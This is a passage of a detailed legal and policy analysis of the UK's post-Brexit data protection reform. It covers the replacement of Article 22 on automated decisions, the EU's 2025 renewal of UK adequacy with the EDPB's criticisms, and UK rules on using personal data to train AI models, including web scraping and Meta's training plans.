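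Twelve days later, on 28 June, the Commission adopted two adequacy decisions on the UK, one under the GDPR and one for law enforcement data. It limited both to four years. Boag-Thomson and White (2025), in *European Commission approves extension of UK adequacy decisions*, point out that no other country's decisions have an expiry date. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, said at the time that it would intervene if anything changed on the British side. The UK government therefore knew that the EU would review British data law by mid-2025, or sooner if that law changed a great deal.

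The government went ahead anyway, and on 10 September 2021 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) opened a consultation, *Data: a new direction*, on a data regime that would be "pro-growth and innovation-friendly" while keeping high standards of protection. DCMS asked whether people agreed with the taskforce that the government should remove Article 22 and allow solely automated decisions wherever a company had an ordinary legal ground for using the data. The campaign group Open Rights Group noted in *Removing the right to human review* that ministers were only asking for evidence at this stage. Ministers had therefore never committed themselves to the option they later dropped. Even so, the Law Society Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, expected it to be the most controversial idea in the consultation.

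### Why ministers gave up abolition in 2022

DCMS received 2,924 responses to its consultation. The vast majority of people who answered the question about abolishing Article 22 opposed the idea, and respondents described human review as a key safeguard. Elizabeth Denham called the proposal a "step backwards" in her last speech as Information Commissioner, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the British data regulator, argued in its *Response to DCMS consultation* (2021) that innovation with data relies on people's trust and their willingness to share information. It also said that its own independence supported adequacy agreements.

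Ministers announced their decision in June 2022, in the UK government's response to *Data: a new direction* (2022). They would keep Article 22 but turn it from a general prohibition into "a right to specific safeguards". Their stated reasons were that respondents valued human review and that some had warned abolition would damage the country's reputation as a trustworthy place for automated decision-making. Many respondents had also raised the flow of data from the EU. Elsewhere in the document, the government answered that a country does not need identical rules to be adequate, and that it expected the UK to keep its adequacy status. It did not connect this to Article 22, or name any proposal that it had softened to protect adequacy.

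The Law Society Gazette called the decision a "concession to public opposition", and formally it was one. But the government went ahead with its plan to make the rules on internal compliance less prescriptive, which most respondents also opposed. The difference may be that a majority of the organisations that responded favoured looser compliance rules. The government reported no such split between organisations and respondents as a whole on Article 22.

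Chambers and Partners' *What did the UK mean by Smart Data use* says that companies had lobbied on automated decisions for some time, often without realising that the law already allowed them if a human had oversight in some circumstances. Abolishing Article 22 would have gained these companies little. The Law Society Gazette observed that the article was a fairly weak protection, since any human scrutiny beyond a rubber stamp took a decision outside it. A company that also served customers in the EU would still have had to follow the European rule there.

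Adequacy may have had an indirect effect here. JD Supra's *Data: a new direction*, a law firm's briefing from 2021, suggested that lighter rules might not be worth having if the UK lost its adequacy status and, with it, easy transfers from Europe. Companies that agreed had a reason not to campaign for abolition. The government also had a reason to avoid it. Julia Lopez, the minister responsible for data, told the House of Commons that the reforms would help make the UK "the world's No. 1 data destination" (Lopez (2022), in *2022 Statement on the Data Consultation*), and that ambition would have been hard to reconcile with new obstacles to data from its largest neighbour.

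Officials may also have shaped the replacement to fit the adequacy test, since a right to safeguards without a ban is close to what the EU's 2018 checklist requires of adequate countries. However, the checklist does not require human review, which the respondents had defended and the government kept. Officials could have dropped it if they had wanted to do only the minimum needed to pass the EU's test. Most likely, opposition at home decided the matter and adequacy made the decision easier to accept. *Data: a new direction*, a comment on the response by the law firm Blake Morgan, said that the more modest reforms made losing adequacy less likely, but that is a judgement about the reforms' effect, not the motive for them.

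### The two bills that failed

The government introduced the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill in July 2022. The bill would have replaced Article 22 with a list of safeguards, as promised, but it would also have given ministers wide powers to change the rules later by statutory instrument, which Parliament can approve or reject but normally cannot amend. According to the Law Society Gazette, a minister could have exempted a type of decision from the rules by declaring that it did not have a "similarly significant effect", and could also have amended or removed the safeguards. The Gazette saw no clear need for the second power and thought it could undo the human review that the government had just promised to keep.

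The bill stalled that September, when Liz Truss became prime minister. Her Digital Secretary, Michelle Donelan, told the Conservative Party conference in October that the government would replace the GDPR with a British system. She said it would look to Israel, Japan, South Korea, Canada and New Zealand as models, all of which had adequacy without having the GDPR. Even while promising to replace the GDPR, she wanted to follow approaches that the Commission had already accepted.

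No replacement appeared. By March 2023 Rishi Sunak was prime minister, and Donelan, now at the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), withdrew the first bill and introduced a second, which again amended the UK GDPR. The government listed keeping EU adequacy among its aims. DSIT's *Public Sector Equality Duty assessment* describes the second bill as a move away from rules that put process and paperwork before effective protection, and gives the use of AI in science as an example of what clearer rules would help. Dropping the plan for a wholly new system is consistent with a concern for adequacy, but the Truss government lasted only seven weeks and left no draft to compare with the second bill.

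The second bill had passed the Commons and was in the House of Lords when Sunak called a general election in May 2024, and it fell when Parliament dissolved. A change of prime minister had delayed the first bill, and adequacy played no part in the failure of either.

### What changed under Labour

Labour won the election in July 2024 and introduced the Data (Use and Access) Bill in October. It kept the previous government's approach, a general permission with a list of safeguards, and did not restore the ban on automated decisions. This suggests that the change of government was not the real reason Britain stayed close to the EU rule. The technology industry association techUK supported the change in the law because it would let organisations automate more low-risk decisions, which it said made up most uses.

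Members of both Houses knew that this could cause trouble with the EU. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU planning to renew British data decision* (2025) reports that Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, listed automated decisions among the points that people had considered risky for adequacy during the debates. The House of Lords European Affairs Committee had also held an inquiry into adequacy in 2024, and wrote to the government in October to stress the value of the status. The bill appeared that same month, so the committee can have had little influence on the first draft. Parliament accepted the risk on the main point and abolished the ban.

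Adequacy may have had more effect on the ministerial powers. The Act lets ministers add to the safeguards and make them more specific, but unlike the earlier bill it forbids them to amend the article that contains them. This made the law easier to defend in Brussels, because the Commission could assess the safeguards without worrying that a minister would soon remove them. The timing also supports this interpretation. In 2022 the adequacy decisions still had three years to run, whereas the 2025 Act became law on 19 June 2025, just over a week before they were originally due to expire. The Commission extended the decisions by six months because it wanted to understand the Act before renewing them.

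However, lawyers and members of the Lords had their own objections to letting ministers rewrite rights by regulation, and these would have been enough to explain the change. Boag-Thomson and White write that the Act and the bill before it were milder than earlier plans partly because of the prospect of losing adequacy, and that Labour kept close to the GDPR to avoid problems in the review. Their view carries some weight because they are practitioners who followed the process, but they cite no document or statement for it and do not say which provisions this concern affected. The Commission renewed both decisions in December 2025.

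### Article 22 and its replacement

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The old UK text was the same as the EU text, which still applies in the EU, so the table also shows where UK and EU law now differ.

| | Old Article 22, still the EU rule | Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited unless necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent | Allowed on almost any ordinary legal ground, with safeguards |
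| Which decisions | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | The same |
| "Solely" automated | Not defined | No meaningful human involvement |
| Special category data | Only with explicit consent, or for a substantial public interest with a basis in law | Similar conditions, so a prohibition remains |
| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to express a view, a chance to contest | The same three, and information about the decision |

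The meaning of "significant decision" has not changed, and the regulator's explanation of it would be familiar in any EU country. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), counts refusing a benefit or a visa as a legal effect, and refusing credit online or rejecting job applicants without human involvement as a similarly significant one. Recommending a film would normally have neither effect. The same decision can affect one person more than another, and an organisation that cannot reliably tell who is significantly affected should give everyone the safeguards.

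Meaningful human involvement matters more, because these articles do not apply to decisions that have it. The Act says little about it, except that one must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. According to the ICO, the human reviewer should look at the decision before it takes effect, understand how the system works and what its limits are, take account of the relevant data, and have the authority to change the result. Somebody has to do this for every decision, so spot checks are not enough, and neither is having designed the system. The ICO's example of sufficient involvement is a personnel manager who reviews the clocking-in records before deciding to warn an employee about lateness. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement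 inconsistently.

Britain has kept a version of the EU's prohibition on fully automated decisions for special category data, which includes data on health, ethnicity and religion. Under Article 22B, a company may not make a significant decision by automated means alone if it relies even partly on such data, unless it meets one of two conditions. Either the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision, or the decision is necessary for a contract or authorised by law and there is also a substantial public interest in using the data.

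Article 22B also restricts the use of "recognised legitimate interests". These are purposes that Parliament has approved in advance, so an organisation using data for one of them need not weigh its interest against the rights of the people concerned. Organisations cannot use this basis for automated decisions, so an organisation that relies on legitimate interests to score applicants automatically has to do the weighing.

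Article 22C sets out the safeguards. It gives people the same four rights whatever the legal ground for the decision, so in that respect it is wider than the rule it replaced. The old British law had a separate procedure for decisions authorised by law, under which the organisation had to notify the person in writing and the person had a month to ask for reconsideration or a new decision by a human. Article 22C includes neither written notice nor a deadline, so it is less precise on those points.

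Article 22D lets the Secretary of State declare, by regulations that both Houses must approve, whether a certain kind of human involvement is meaningful and whether a kind of decision has a similarly significant effect. The Gazette had warned that under the earlier bill a minister could use such a power to exempt decisions that exclude people from benefits. On the ICO's reading, that should not be possible under the Act, because refusing a benefit has a legal effect and the power to classify decisions covers only the "similarly significant" category. Credit and recruitment decisions fall in that category, though, so a future minister could take some of them out of the rules without changing the safeguards. This is now the easiest way to weaken the law, and anyone assessing British adequacy would want to watch how ministers use it.

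The Act also changed the rules for the police and the intelligence services. The police may withhold the safeguards from a person for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as automated only if the process gives no human the opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The opportunity is enough even if no one uses it, so this test is much easier to meet than one requiring meaningful involvement. The police rules are directly relevant to the UK's separate adequacy decision for law enforcement data.

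### A loan refusal under each rule

Suppose a woman applies for a loan on a bank's website. Software checks her income, spending and repayment history and refuses her. No employee sees the application. Both laws treat this as a solely automated decision with a significant effect.

In the EU, the bank needs an exception to the ban to make this decision automatically. It will probably argue that automation is necessary for entering into a contract. That argument is stronger for an online lender that handles thousands of applications a day than for a small bank whose staff could read them all. If the argument fails, and the bank has neither her explicit consent nor a law that authorises the decision, the refusal was unlawful, even if the bank was willing to review it. If the argument succeeds, she can ask for a human to review her case, and she can give her side and contest the result.

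In the UK, the bank does not have to show that the automated decision is necessary. It needs only an ordinary legal ground, such as legitimate interests. If it relies on legitimate interests, it must weigh its interest in quick lending against her interests. It must tell her about the decision, let her make representations, give her access to a human and let her contest the outcome. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* adds that, under the draft guidance, the information must be specific to her decision.

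If she acts, her position after the refusal is nearly the same under both laws. Most of what she has lost in Britain is protection that doesn't depend on her acting. A European regulator can object to the bank's whole practice because it lacks an exception, while a British one has to look for a missing safeguard or a faulty legal ground. In both places, what she can do with her rights depends on how well the bank explains its decision and on who reviews the case. Mike (2026) argues that under the EU rule, methods for explaining AI systems are legally necessary if people are to contest decisions, but are not enough without genuine human oversight. The same is true of Article 22C.

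If the software in the example also used information about her health, a prohibition would apply again and the British bank would probably need her explicit consent for all the data. If the bank bought a score from a credit agency and followed it almost automatically, EU law would treat the agency as having made a decision, under the SCHUFA judgment. The Act does not settle whether the decision happens when someone calculates the score or when someone uses it, a question Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer raised in 2021. British courts may take account of SCHUFA but do not have to follow it, because the CJEU issued it after Brexit. The ICO's draft definition of a decision is broad enough to cover a score, because it includes conclusions that may influence what others do.

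### Start dates and guidance

The ministerial powers took effect on 19 June 2025, and the rest of Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the articles do not apply to earlier decisions, and describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The ICO published its draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, similarly described a shift to "a right of challenge with safeguards". It published a report on automated recruitment decisions the same day, which suggests that it expects the new rules to matter first in recruitment.

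The guidance was still not final in the autumn. The ICO said in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that it would leave the previous version available until the new one was final, and that the new text would feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026) reports that regulations requiring the ICO to write that code came into force on 12 May 2026. The code will carry more weight than guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases and the ICO will have to consider it when enforcing the law, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

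On 30 September 2026 a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's work and powers (DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026)). Six weeks later, its report on AI in online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described both the guidance and the code as forthcoming. So companies have been taking decisions under the new articles since February with only draft guidance on how much human involvement is enough.

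## The EU's examination of the British reform in 2025

The European Commission renewed both British adequacy decisions on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before Britain's new rules on automated decisions (Articles 22A to 22D) took effect. It did not make renewal conditional on any change to the Act. The EDPB did not oppose renewal, but it thought the Commission had examined several points too briefly, including ministers' power to redefine which decisions count as automated. The Commission responded to part of this criticism by adding explanations and committing to monitor how the UK uses the new law.

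### Extension, draft and renewal

The 2021 decisions were due to expire on 27 June 2025. According to *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2574* (2025), the renewal decision under the GDPR, the Commission had chosen a four-year term because it expected the UK to adopt a different data protection regime after Brexit. In the spring of 2025 the UK Parliament was still debating the Data (Use and Access) Bill and could still amend it. The Commission wanted to assess "a stable legal framework", so it proposed a six-month extension. The EDPB gave an opinion on the proposal in May, and the Commission adopted the extension on 24 June.

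The Act was already law when the Commission issued its draft renewals on 22 July, so British ministers could no longer change the text without going back to Parliament. If EU bodies disliked a provision, the UK could offer explanations, guidance or promises about how it would use a power. Otherwise the Commission could only refuse or narrow the renewal. Any EU influence on the Act's wording must have come earlier, through private talks or ministers' guesses about what the Commission would accept.

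The EDPB adopted two opinions on 16 October, *Opinion 26/2025* (2025) on the decision under the GDPR and *Opinion 27/2025* (2025) on the one for police data. Members voted for both unanimously, according to the EDPB's minutes (2025). The member states then approved the decisions, and the Commission adopted them in December. Both will expire on 27 December 2031 unless the Commission extends them. Lewis Silkin's *EU Santa delivers expected, but still welcome, gift of adequacy this Christmas* (2025) describes the result as expected.

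The renewal covers more data than the 2021 decision. The Commission excluded data sent for British immigration control in 2021 because British law let officials set aside people's data rights for that purpose without proper safeguards. The Court of Appeal in London ruled against the provision in 2021 and again in 2023. Ministers added safeguards after each ruling, and the Commission then dropped the exclusion. These changes are weak evidence of EU pressure because British judges forced them, although the judges were applying a requirement that the UK had inherited from the GDPR.

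### Why the Commission accepted the new rules on automated decisions

The Commission gave two reasons for accepting the new rules.

The Commission's first argument was that people can still obtain human intervention whenever a company makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone, whether or not the data is sensitive. This is a good argument under the EU's 2018 checklist, which does not mention human review. But the Commission did not explain why losing the general ban on such decisions does no harm, or mention the SCHUFA judgment, which supports the opposite view.

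The Commission's second reason was that British rules on automated decisions are unlikely to affect Europeans much, because the company in the EU that collected the data will typically make the decision itself, under the GDPR. The Commission had used this argument for Japan in 2019 and South Korea in 2021, and the General Court had accepted a version of it for the United States three months before the British renewal, so refusing to apply it to the UK would have been awkward.

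The argument is probably weaker for the UK, though. It fails when a European company passes a file to a foreign company that makes its own decision. Such cases may well be more common with the UK than with Japan or South Korea, because the EU and British economies are so closely linked. The Commission gave no figures on how common they are.

The EDPB said the new approach departed from the previous one by emphasising safeguards instead of restriction. It also wrote that Article 22C requires safeguards that ensure an adequate level of protection, and it welcomed the definition of human involvement. But because the approach had "yet to be tested in practice", the EDPB said the Commission should say more about the likely effects, particularly as AI develops, and monitor them.

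Neither body, then, treated a ban on automated decisions as a condition of adequacy, a question the 2018 checklist had left open. Other governments can now cite the UK as a country that abolished its general ban and kept its adequacy status, though the CJEU could still disagree with both bodies.

### Ministers' power to change the rules

Several parts of the Act let the Secretary of State change data protection rules by regulation. The Commission went through the limits on each power:

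- **Recognised legitimate interests and reuse of data.** Ministers may add to the lists of approved purposes only to safeguard certain public interests, such as public security or the prevention of crime. The Commission concluded that companies could not rely on these lists for commercial purposes.
- **Special category data.** Ministers may add new kinds of sensitive data, but may not remove existing ones or alter the conditions for using them.
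- **Automated decisions.** Ministers who redefine meaningful human involvement or similarly significant effects must consult the regulator and win a vote in both Houses, and they may not amend the safeguards in Article 22C.

The ban on amending Article 22C protects people less than it seems to, because the article does not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement. Without amending the article, a minister could declare that an employee who approves a batch of automated refusals with one click is meaningfully involved. The people refused would then have no right under Article 22C to an explanation or a human review. A British court might strike down a definition that made the word "meaningful" empty, but a moderate loosening would probably survive. The Commission did not discuss this possibility.

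The EDPB found the scope of these powers unclear and asked the Commission to analyse them, though it welcomed the power to add safeguards. In its opinion on police data, which concerns almost identical powers, it went further and warned that their extent "could give rise to notable concern", given how fast AI and similar technologies are changing.

### The new regulator

Adequacy requires an independent data regulator, and the Act replaced the single Information Commissioner with a board, the Information Commission. The King appoints its chair on the Secretary of State's recommendation and can remove the chair only at the request of both Houses of Parliament. The Secretary of State appoints the other non-executive members after an open competition, can dismiss them only for a reason listed in the law, such as serious misconduct, and must give a dismissed member a statement of reasons. The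 European Commission considered these protections sufficient.

The EDPB agreed that a board can be as independent as a single commissioner. It also welcomed Labour's removal of a clause in the Conservatives' second bill that would have made the regulator consider the Secretary of State's opinion when using its powers. On this point, Labour's version was again easier to defend in Brussels, but the EDPB's approval does not show why Labour dropped the clause.

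Two other points worried the EDPB more. One was that the Act requires the regulator to consider the promotion of innovation and competition, which gives AI companies an extra argument for leniency. The Commission had said in its draft that EU law also balances data protection against other aims. The EDPB objected that the GDPR passages the Commission cited do not instruct a regulator to pursue those aims, and asked for a rewording. The Commission changed the sentence slightly but kept the comparison and the citations.

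The second point was enforcement. In August 2025, after the draft came out, the British regulator proposed to prioritise complaints and pursue only some of them. The EDPB wanted the Commission to assess this plan, and the Commission added complaint handling to the issues it would monitor. The Commission also reported that the regulator had handled about 40,000 complaints a year since 2021 and had issued 120 reprimands and 12 fines. Twelve fines seem few for that many complaints, but the comparison means little without similar figures for EU regulators.

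Ministers can order the regulator to write a code of practice on a given subject, and the regulator must consult the Secretary of State while preparing it. The EDPB also asked the Commission to watch how this affects the regulator's independence, a matter that later became relevant to AI.

### Sending European data on from Britain

The Act also changed the rules on onward transfers. Ministers may now approve a destination if protection there is "not materially lower" than in the UK. The EDPB noted that the new list of factors for ministers to consider omits several from the old one, including the destination's rules on security services' access to data, its case law, and the independence of its data regulator.

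British officials assured the Commission that ministers would still consider foreign surveillance laws and case law, and the Commission accepted this. The law's list of factors is not exhaustive, so ministers may consider these but are not required to. Surveillance is an important issue to leave to an assurance that a later government could ignore, since the CJEU annulled two decisions on the United States over it.

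Since 2021 the UK has approved only two new destinations for personal data, South Korea and American companies in the Data Privacy Framework that have joined its British extension. The EU recognises both. But if the CJEU annulled the EU's decision on the Data Privacy Framework, the British approval would not automatically end, and European data might still reach American companies through the UK.

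The EDPB also asked how ministers could approve transfers to a single company or recipient in a country without adequate protection, since a company's promises cannot create rights that its country's courts don't enforce. The Commission's final text does not address this. It does clearly warn that Britain would undermine the protection of European data if it ever accepted certificates under the Cross-Border Privacy Rules as a basis for transfers. The United States, Japan and others run this certification scheme for companies, and the UK is an associate member, a status that does not currently allow any transfers. The decision has no comparable warning about automated decisions.

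### Automated decisions by the police

A separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive, governs police data, so the Commission had to renew a second adequacy decision. It renewed this one on the same day and with the same expiry date. According to eucrim, the decision also binds Ireland and Denmark, which have opt-outs in justice matters, and the four non-EU countries in the Schengen area.

The British police may now make significant automated decisions on any lawful basis if they provide safeguards, except where they use sensitive data. The EDPB observed that people "generally lose the right to not be subjected to automated decisions". It asked the Commission to explain in more detail why the new approach still protected people sufficiently.

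The EDPB's most specific objection concerned the exemption that lets the police withhold the safeguards and have a human reconsider the decision afterwards. The person affected may not know about the decision, so their protection depends on that later review. The EDPB contrasted this with a 2022 judgment on airline passenger records, in which the CJEU required a human to check the result of automated screening before the authorities act on it. It urged the Commission to evaluate the exemption and warned that loose criteria or delays could leave decisions without real scrutiny, but it did not claim that the exemption made British law inadequate.

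The opinion also mentions that the police no longer have to record why they consulted or disclosed data. That could make it harder to establish later whether officers had a proper reason for running someone's details through a system.

The Commission wrongly wrote in the GDPR decision that the Act gives the intelligence services "the same definition" of an automated decision as Article 22A gives companies, although it correctly stated the services' looser test in a footnote.

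### Was the Commission too lenient?

Campaigners had asked the Commission to look harder at the British reform before it published its draft. Open Rights Group criticised the result in *UK adequacy decision*, an article for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups. The group called the draft "rather complacent" and the final decision "a mixed bag". It argued that the Commission underestimated what ministers could do by regulation, accepted British assurances on onward transfers too easily, and overlooked a near-total collapse in enforcement by the regulator. It also doubted the regulator's independence, citing the recent removal of the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, which it considered politically motivated.

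The criticisms vary in strength. Open Rights Group says that ministers could use their powers to legalise commercial uses of data or to narrow the definition of special category data. The Commission cited specific provisions of the Act that seem to rule out both, and the group's article offers no legal argument against them. The claim that nothing in law protects appointments to the regulator from political interference is also overstated, since the Act requires selection on merit. The criticisms are stronger on automated decisions, where ministers can shrink the group of people who have safeguards, and on transfers, where protection depends partly on a promise.

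They were also right that the draft had gaps. Comparing the EDPB's requests with the final GDPR decision shows how far the Commission filled them.

| What the EDPB asked the Commission to do | What the final decision contains |
|---|---|
| Confirm that companies relying on recognised legitimate interests may use data only where necessary and proportionate | A sentence confirming it |
| Describe how the regulator's members gain and lose office | A full description |
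| Assess the wider national security exemptions for the police | A short assessment |
| Distinguish warrants for bulk datasets from new, lighter authorisations | A corrected description |
| Name the areas where ministers could diverge from EU law by regulation | A general undertaking to watch ministers' regulations |
| Say more about the practical effects of the rules on automated decisions | Two general reasons, without figures or examples |
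| Explain how ministers could approve transfers to a single company abroad | Nothing |
| Consider British orders that make companies remove encryption | Nothing |

The Commission mostly supplied missing descriptions of British law. It did less where the EDPB wanted it to judge how ministers or companies might behave. A comment from the University of East Anglia's law school concludes that the EDPB's concerns shaped the conditions of renewal but did not prevent it. That is fair as regards monitoring, but the expiry date was already in the July draft.

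The case for the Commission is that British law is still equivalent in substance. The UK kept most of the GDPR, including people's rights to see, correct and erase their data. A Briton refused a loan by software can still challenge the refusal much as a German can. The EDPB welcomed the "continuing alignment" of the two systems. Under the legal test, the Commission has to assess the law as it stands and respond if that law changes, so it cannot withhold adequacy because a later minister might misuse a power.

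Political convenience may also have helped. In the European Commission's press release *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow* (2025), Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, called the UK an important strategic partner and the adequacy decisions a central pillar of the partnership. A commissioner would say this about almost any renewal, so it is weak evidence about the legal assessment.

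Open Rights Group also argues that the Commission encouraged Britain to diverge from EU rules by playing down the problems. In the Brexit negotiations, the EU refused to let the UK pick parts of the single market, and the UK ended up moving closer to EU rules. The group argues that the Commission set no such boundary on data protection. The chronology only partly supports this, because British ministers were discussing the abolition of Article 22 in 2021, before the Commission had taken any position on it. But Labour removed the general ban in 2025 although lawyers had named this as a risk to adequacy, which suggests that ministers expected the Commission to tolerate the change. The Commission did tolerate it, and future ministers will take that into account.

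### What a later minister would have to consider

A UK minister might declare, after consulting the regulator and winning a vote in both Houses, that one employee approving an automated shortlist in bulk counts as meaningful human involvement. Under the European Commission's renewal decision, the UK should promptly report any material change of this kind. If the Commission concludes that protection may no longer be adequate, it asks the UK to fix the problem within three months at most, though it can extend that period. If the UK does not, the Commission starts the procedure to suspend or repeal the decision, or to attach conditions to it.

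Open Rights Group welcomed this mechanism, but it is less new than the group implies, because the 2021 decisions already provided for monitoring, suspension and repeal. The new element is that the Commission expressly lists regulations made by ministers among the things it will monitor.

If the Commission complained, the minister would have a good reply. The Commission itself wrote that British rules on automated decisions are unlikely to affect data from the EU. If so, loosening those rules is unlikely to affect that data either. The Commission could answer that its other reason, the right to human intervention in every significant case, no longer held. But it would be arguing against half of its own reasoning, and the dispute might well end in a compromise. Open Rights Group mentions one possible compromise, in which extra rules would protect only European data, as in Japan, and British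 residents would live under the looser rule.

The UK's adequacy decision has an expiry date, so the Commission has to act to continue it, with the member states' approval, whereas for every other country it has to act to end a decision. The first review is due after four years, at the end of 2029, and will produce a public report. If the Commission still finds British law adequate, it should start the extension process by the end of June 2031. The extension would in principle last another four years.

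A minister who changed the rules in 2027 would risk a slow dispute that the Commission might prefer to avoid. The same change in 2030 or 2031 would come during a renewal, when a few sceptical governments could obstruct the renewal by withholding their votes. But the Commission extended the decisions in June 2025 when it had not finished its work, and it would probably do so again rather than let the data flow lapse by accident.

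Open Rights Group mainly fears that a government led by Nigel Farage could use the powers to break suddenly with EU rules. Such a government might not mind losing adequacy, in which case the threat of losing it would not be a deterrent. The Commission also called Britain's continued membership of the European Convention on Human Rights a particularly important element of its assessment, so a government that left the convention would put adequacy at risk even if it did not change data protection law.

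The government in office in 2026 has been moving closer to the EU instead. The Council of the EU's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026), from the summit in Brussels on 20 November, commits both sides to closer cooperation. Peers (2026) explains in *The ‘Goldilocks’ reset of UK/EU relations* that the agreements bring back dynamic alignment, under which the UK keeps matching EU law as it changes, for the first time since Brexit. He calls the reversal modest, and the legal texts had not been published when he wrote. A government with this agenda has little reason to start a dispute over what counts as human involvement.

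Ministers used a related power in 2026 when they ordered the code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The EDPB had asked the Commission to monitor this type of order. The order lets the regulator decide the code's content, but the regulator has to consult the Secretary of State on the draft. A minister who wants a generous reading of "meaningful" can therefore first argue for it in that consultation, without asking Parliament to vote on a new definition.

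## The United Kingdom: training data and rules for AI models

Ministers spent four years rewriting the rules on automated decisions, but companies that build AI models care more about which data they may train on and what a law on the models themselves would require. Adequacy matters for training only when the data is personal. The 2025 Act kept Britain's rules on training with personal data close to the EU's, and the clearest difference so far came from regulators applying the same rules at different speeds. Copyright and model safety are outside the adequacy test, and ministers have responded to other pressures in those areas.

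### Research, reuse and recognised interests

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* gives developers no special permission to train AI on personal data, but it loosens some general rules that they can use. These changes took full effect on 5 February 2026.

One concerns scientific research, which data protection law restricts less than most other uses of personal data. The Act defines it as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded, commercial or not. Technological development counts if it meets that description, and only public health studies must also be in the public interest. A company that develops a new kind of language model could plausibly call its training runs research, but a bank that tunes an existing chatbot on its customers' messages would have a weaker case. The Act doesn't specify which AI training qualifies, so the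 regulator and the courts will have to decide.

The definition is closer to EU law than it seems. The preamble to the GDPR already says that scientific research should be read broadly, including technological development and privately funded research. Britain moved this broad reading into a binding article and added the word "commercial". The Act also lets people consent to an area of research when scientists cannot yet say exactly how they will use the data, an idea also found in the preamble.

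Under the Act's new Article 8A, an organisation that wants to use data for a new purpose normally has to consider how that purpose relates to the original one, how it obtained the data, how sensitive the data is, how the reuse could affect people and what safeguards exist. It can skip this assessment for purposes the law treats as compatible. These include scientific research, if the organisation follows separate safeguards for research, and a list of other purposes that, according to the ICO's summary, includes collecting taxes and meeting legal obligations.

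Suppose a phone company recorded customer calls to check the quality of its service and now wants to train a speech recognition model on them. If the project counts as research, the company does not have to show that training is compatible with the original purpose. Under the Act, compatibility alone does not make a use lawful, so the company still needs a legal ground. This would normally be legitimate interests, which would require the company to weigh its interest against its customers' rights and let them object. If it recorded the calls with the customers' consent, it cannot rely on the research rule and has to ask for their consent again.

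An organisation that uses personal data for a recognised legitimate interest need not weigh that interest against those of the people concerned, but the Act's list of such interests does not include AI training. The list covers disclosures to bodies that carry out public tasks, national security and defence, emergencies, crime, and the protection of vulnerable people. Ministers may extend it for public objectives that include an important economic interest of the country, so a minister might try to add AI training. That would contradict the Commission's understanding, when it renewed adequacy, that the list was closed to commercial purposes.

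### Scraping the web

A developer that collects web pages to train a model therefore relies on ordinary legitimate interests, as it would in the EU. The limit on changing purposes barely affects the developer. Under the Act's wording, the limit depends on the purpose for which the organisation itself collected the data, and here that purpose was training from the start.

The ICO opened a consultation on this in January 2024 and received 93 responses, 77 of them from organisations. It published its conclusions in *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models*. Legitimate interests is the only available ground, it decided, because none of the others fits:

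- **Consent** fails because the developer has no relationship with the people whose pages it collects, and they could hardly withdraw consent later if that meant retraining the model.
- **Contract** fails because those people have no contract with the developer.
- **Legal obligation and vital interests** fail because no law requires scraping, and training a model does not protect anyone's life.
- **Public task** fails because commercial developers have no official role, and the ICO thought it highly unlikely to work for public bodies either.

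The developer then has to pass the same three-step test of interest, necessity and balance that the EDPB applied in its opinion on AI models. The ICO warned developers not to assume that innovation benefits society and asked them for evidence of the benefits.

The ICO became stricter on necessity after the consultation. It had first thought that most generative AI training would need data on the scale that scraping provides. Publishers and other creative businesses replied that developers could license data from companies that had collected it openly. The ICO now expects developers to explain why they could not use such a source.

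The weighing is also difficult because people rarely know that a company has collected their data from a website, so they cannot object. The ICO said that developers who leave people uninformed are likely to fail this step. It knew that many developers were not meeting their basic duty to inform people, and encouraged them to find better ways of doing so and to talk to the regulator.

Under the written rules, a developer would gain little by choosing London over Dublin. Neither the ICO nor the EDPB settled how developers can lawfully use sensitive data that they scrape by accident.

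### Meta's use of British posts

The regulators had a case to apply this to in 2024, when Meta planned to train generative AI on what people had posted on Facebook and Instagram. Unlike a scraper, a social network already has a relationship with its users and can tell them its plans, but it is also reusing material they gave it for another purpose.

Open Rights Group asked the ICO for a legally binding order to stop the training unless users opted in. The ICO instead asked Meta to wait, and on 14 June Meta announced a pause. The ICO (2024) welcomed the pause, saying the public had to be able to trust that companies would respect its privacy rights "from the outset". ITPro's *Meta will go ahead with plans to use UK data* notes that the pause covered British and EU users. The Irish data protection authority, which supervises Meta for the whole EU because its European headquarters are in Dublin,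 had also asked for a delay.

Britain and the EU then moved at different speeds. On 13 September 2024 Meta said it would resume AI training in Britain, after making it simpler for users to object and giving them more time to do so. The ICO said that day that it would monitor Meta but had not given regulatory approval, and that Meta had to demonstrate its compliance. It repeated this to the campaigners later that month in a letter, which they published as *ICO response to ORG complaint against Meta and AI* (2024). Their article *ICO fails UK Meta users* criticised the regulator.

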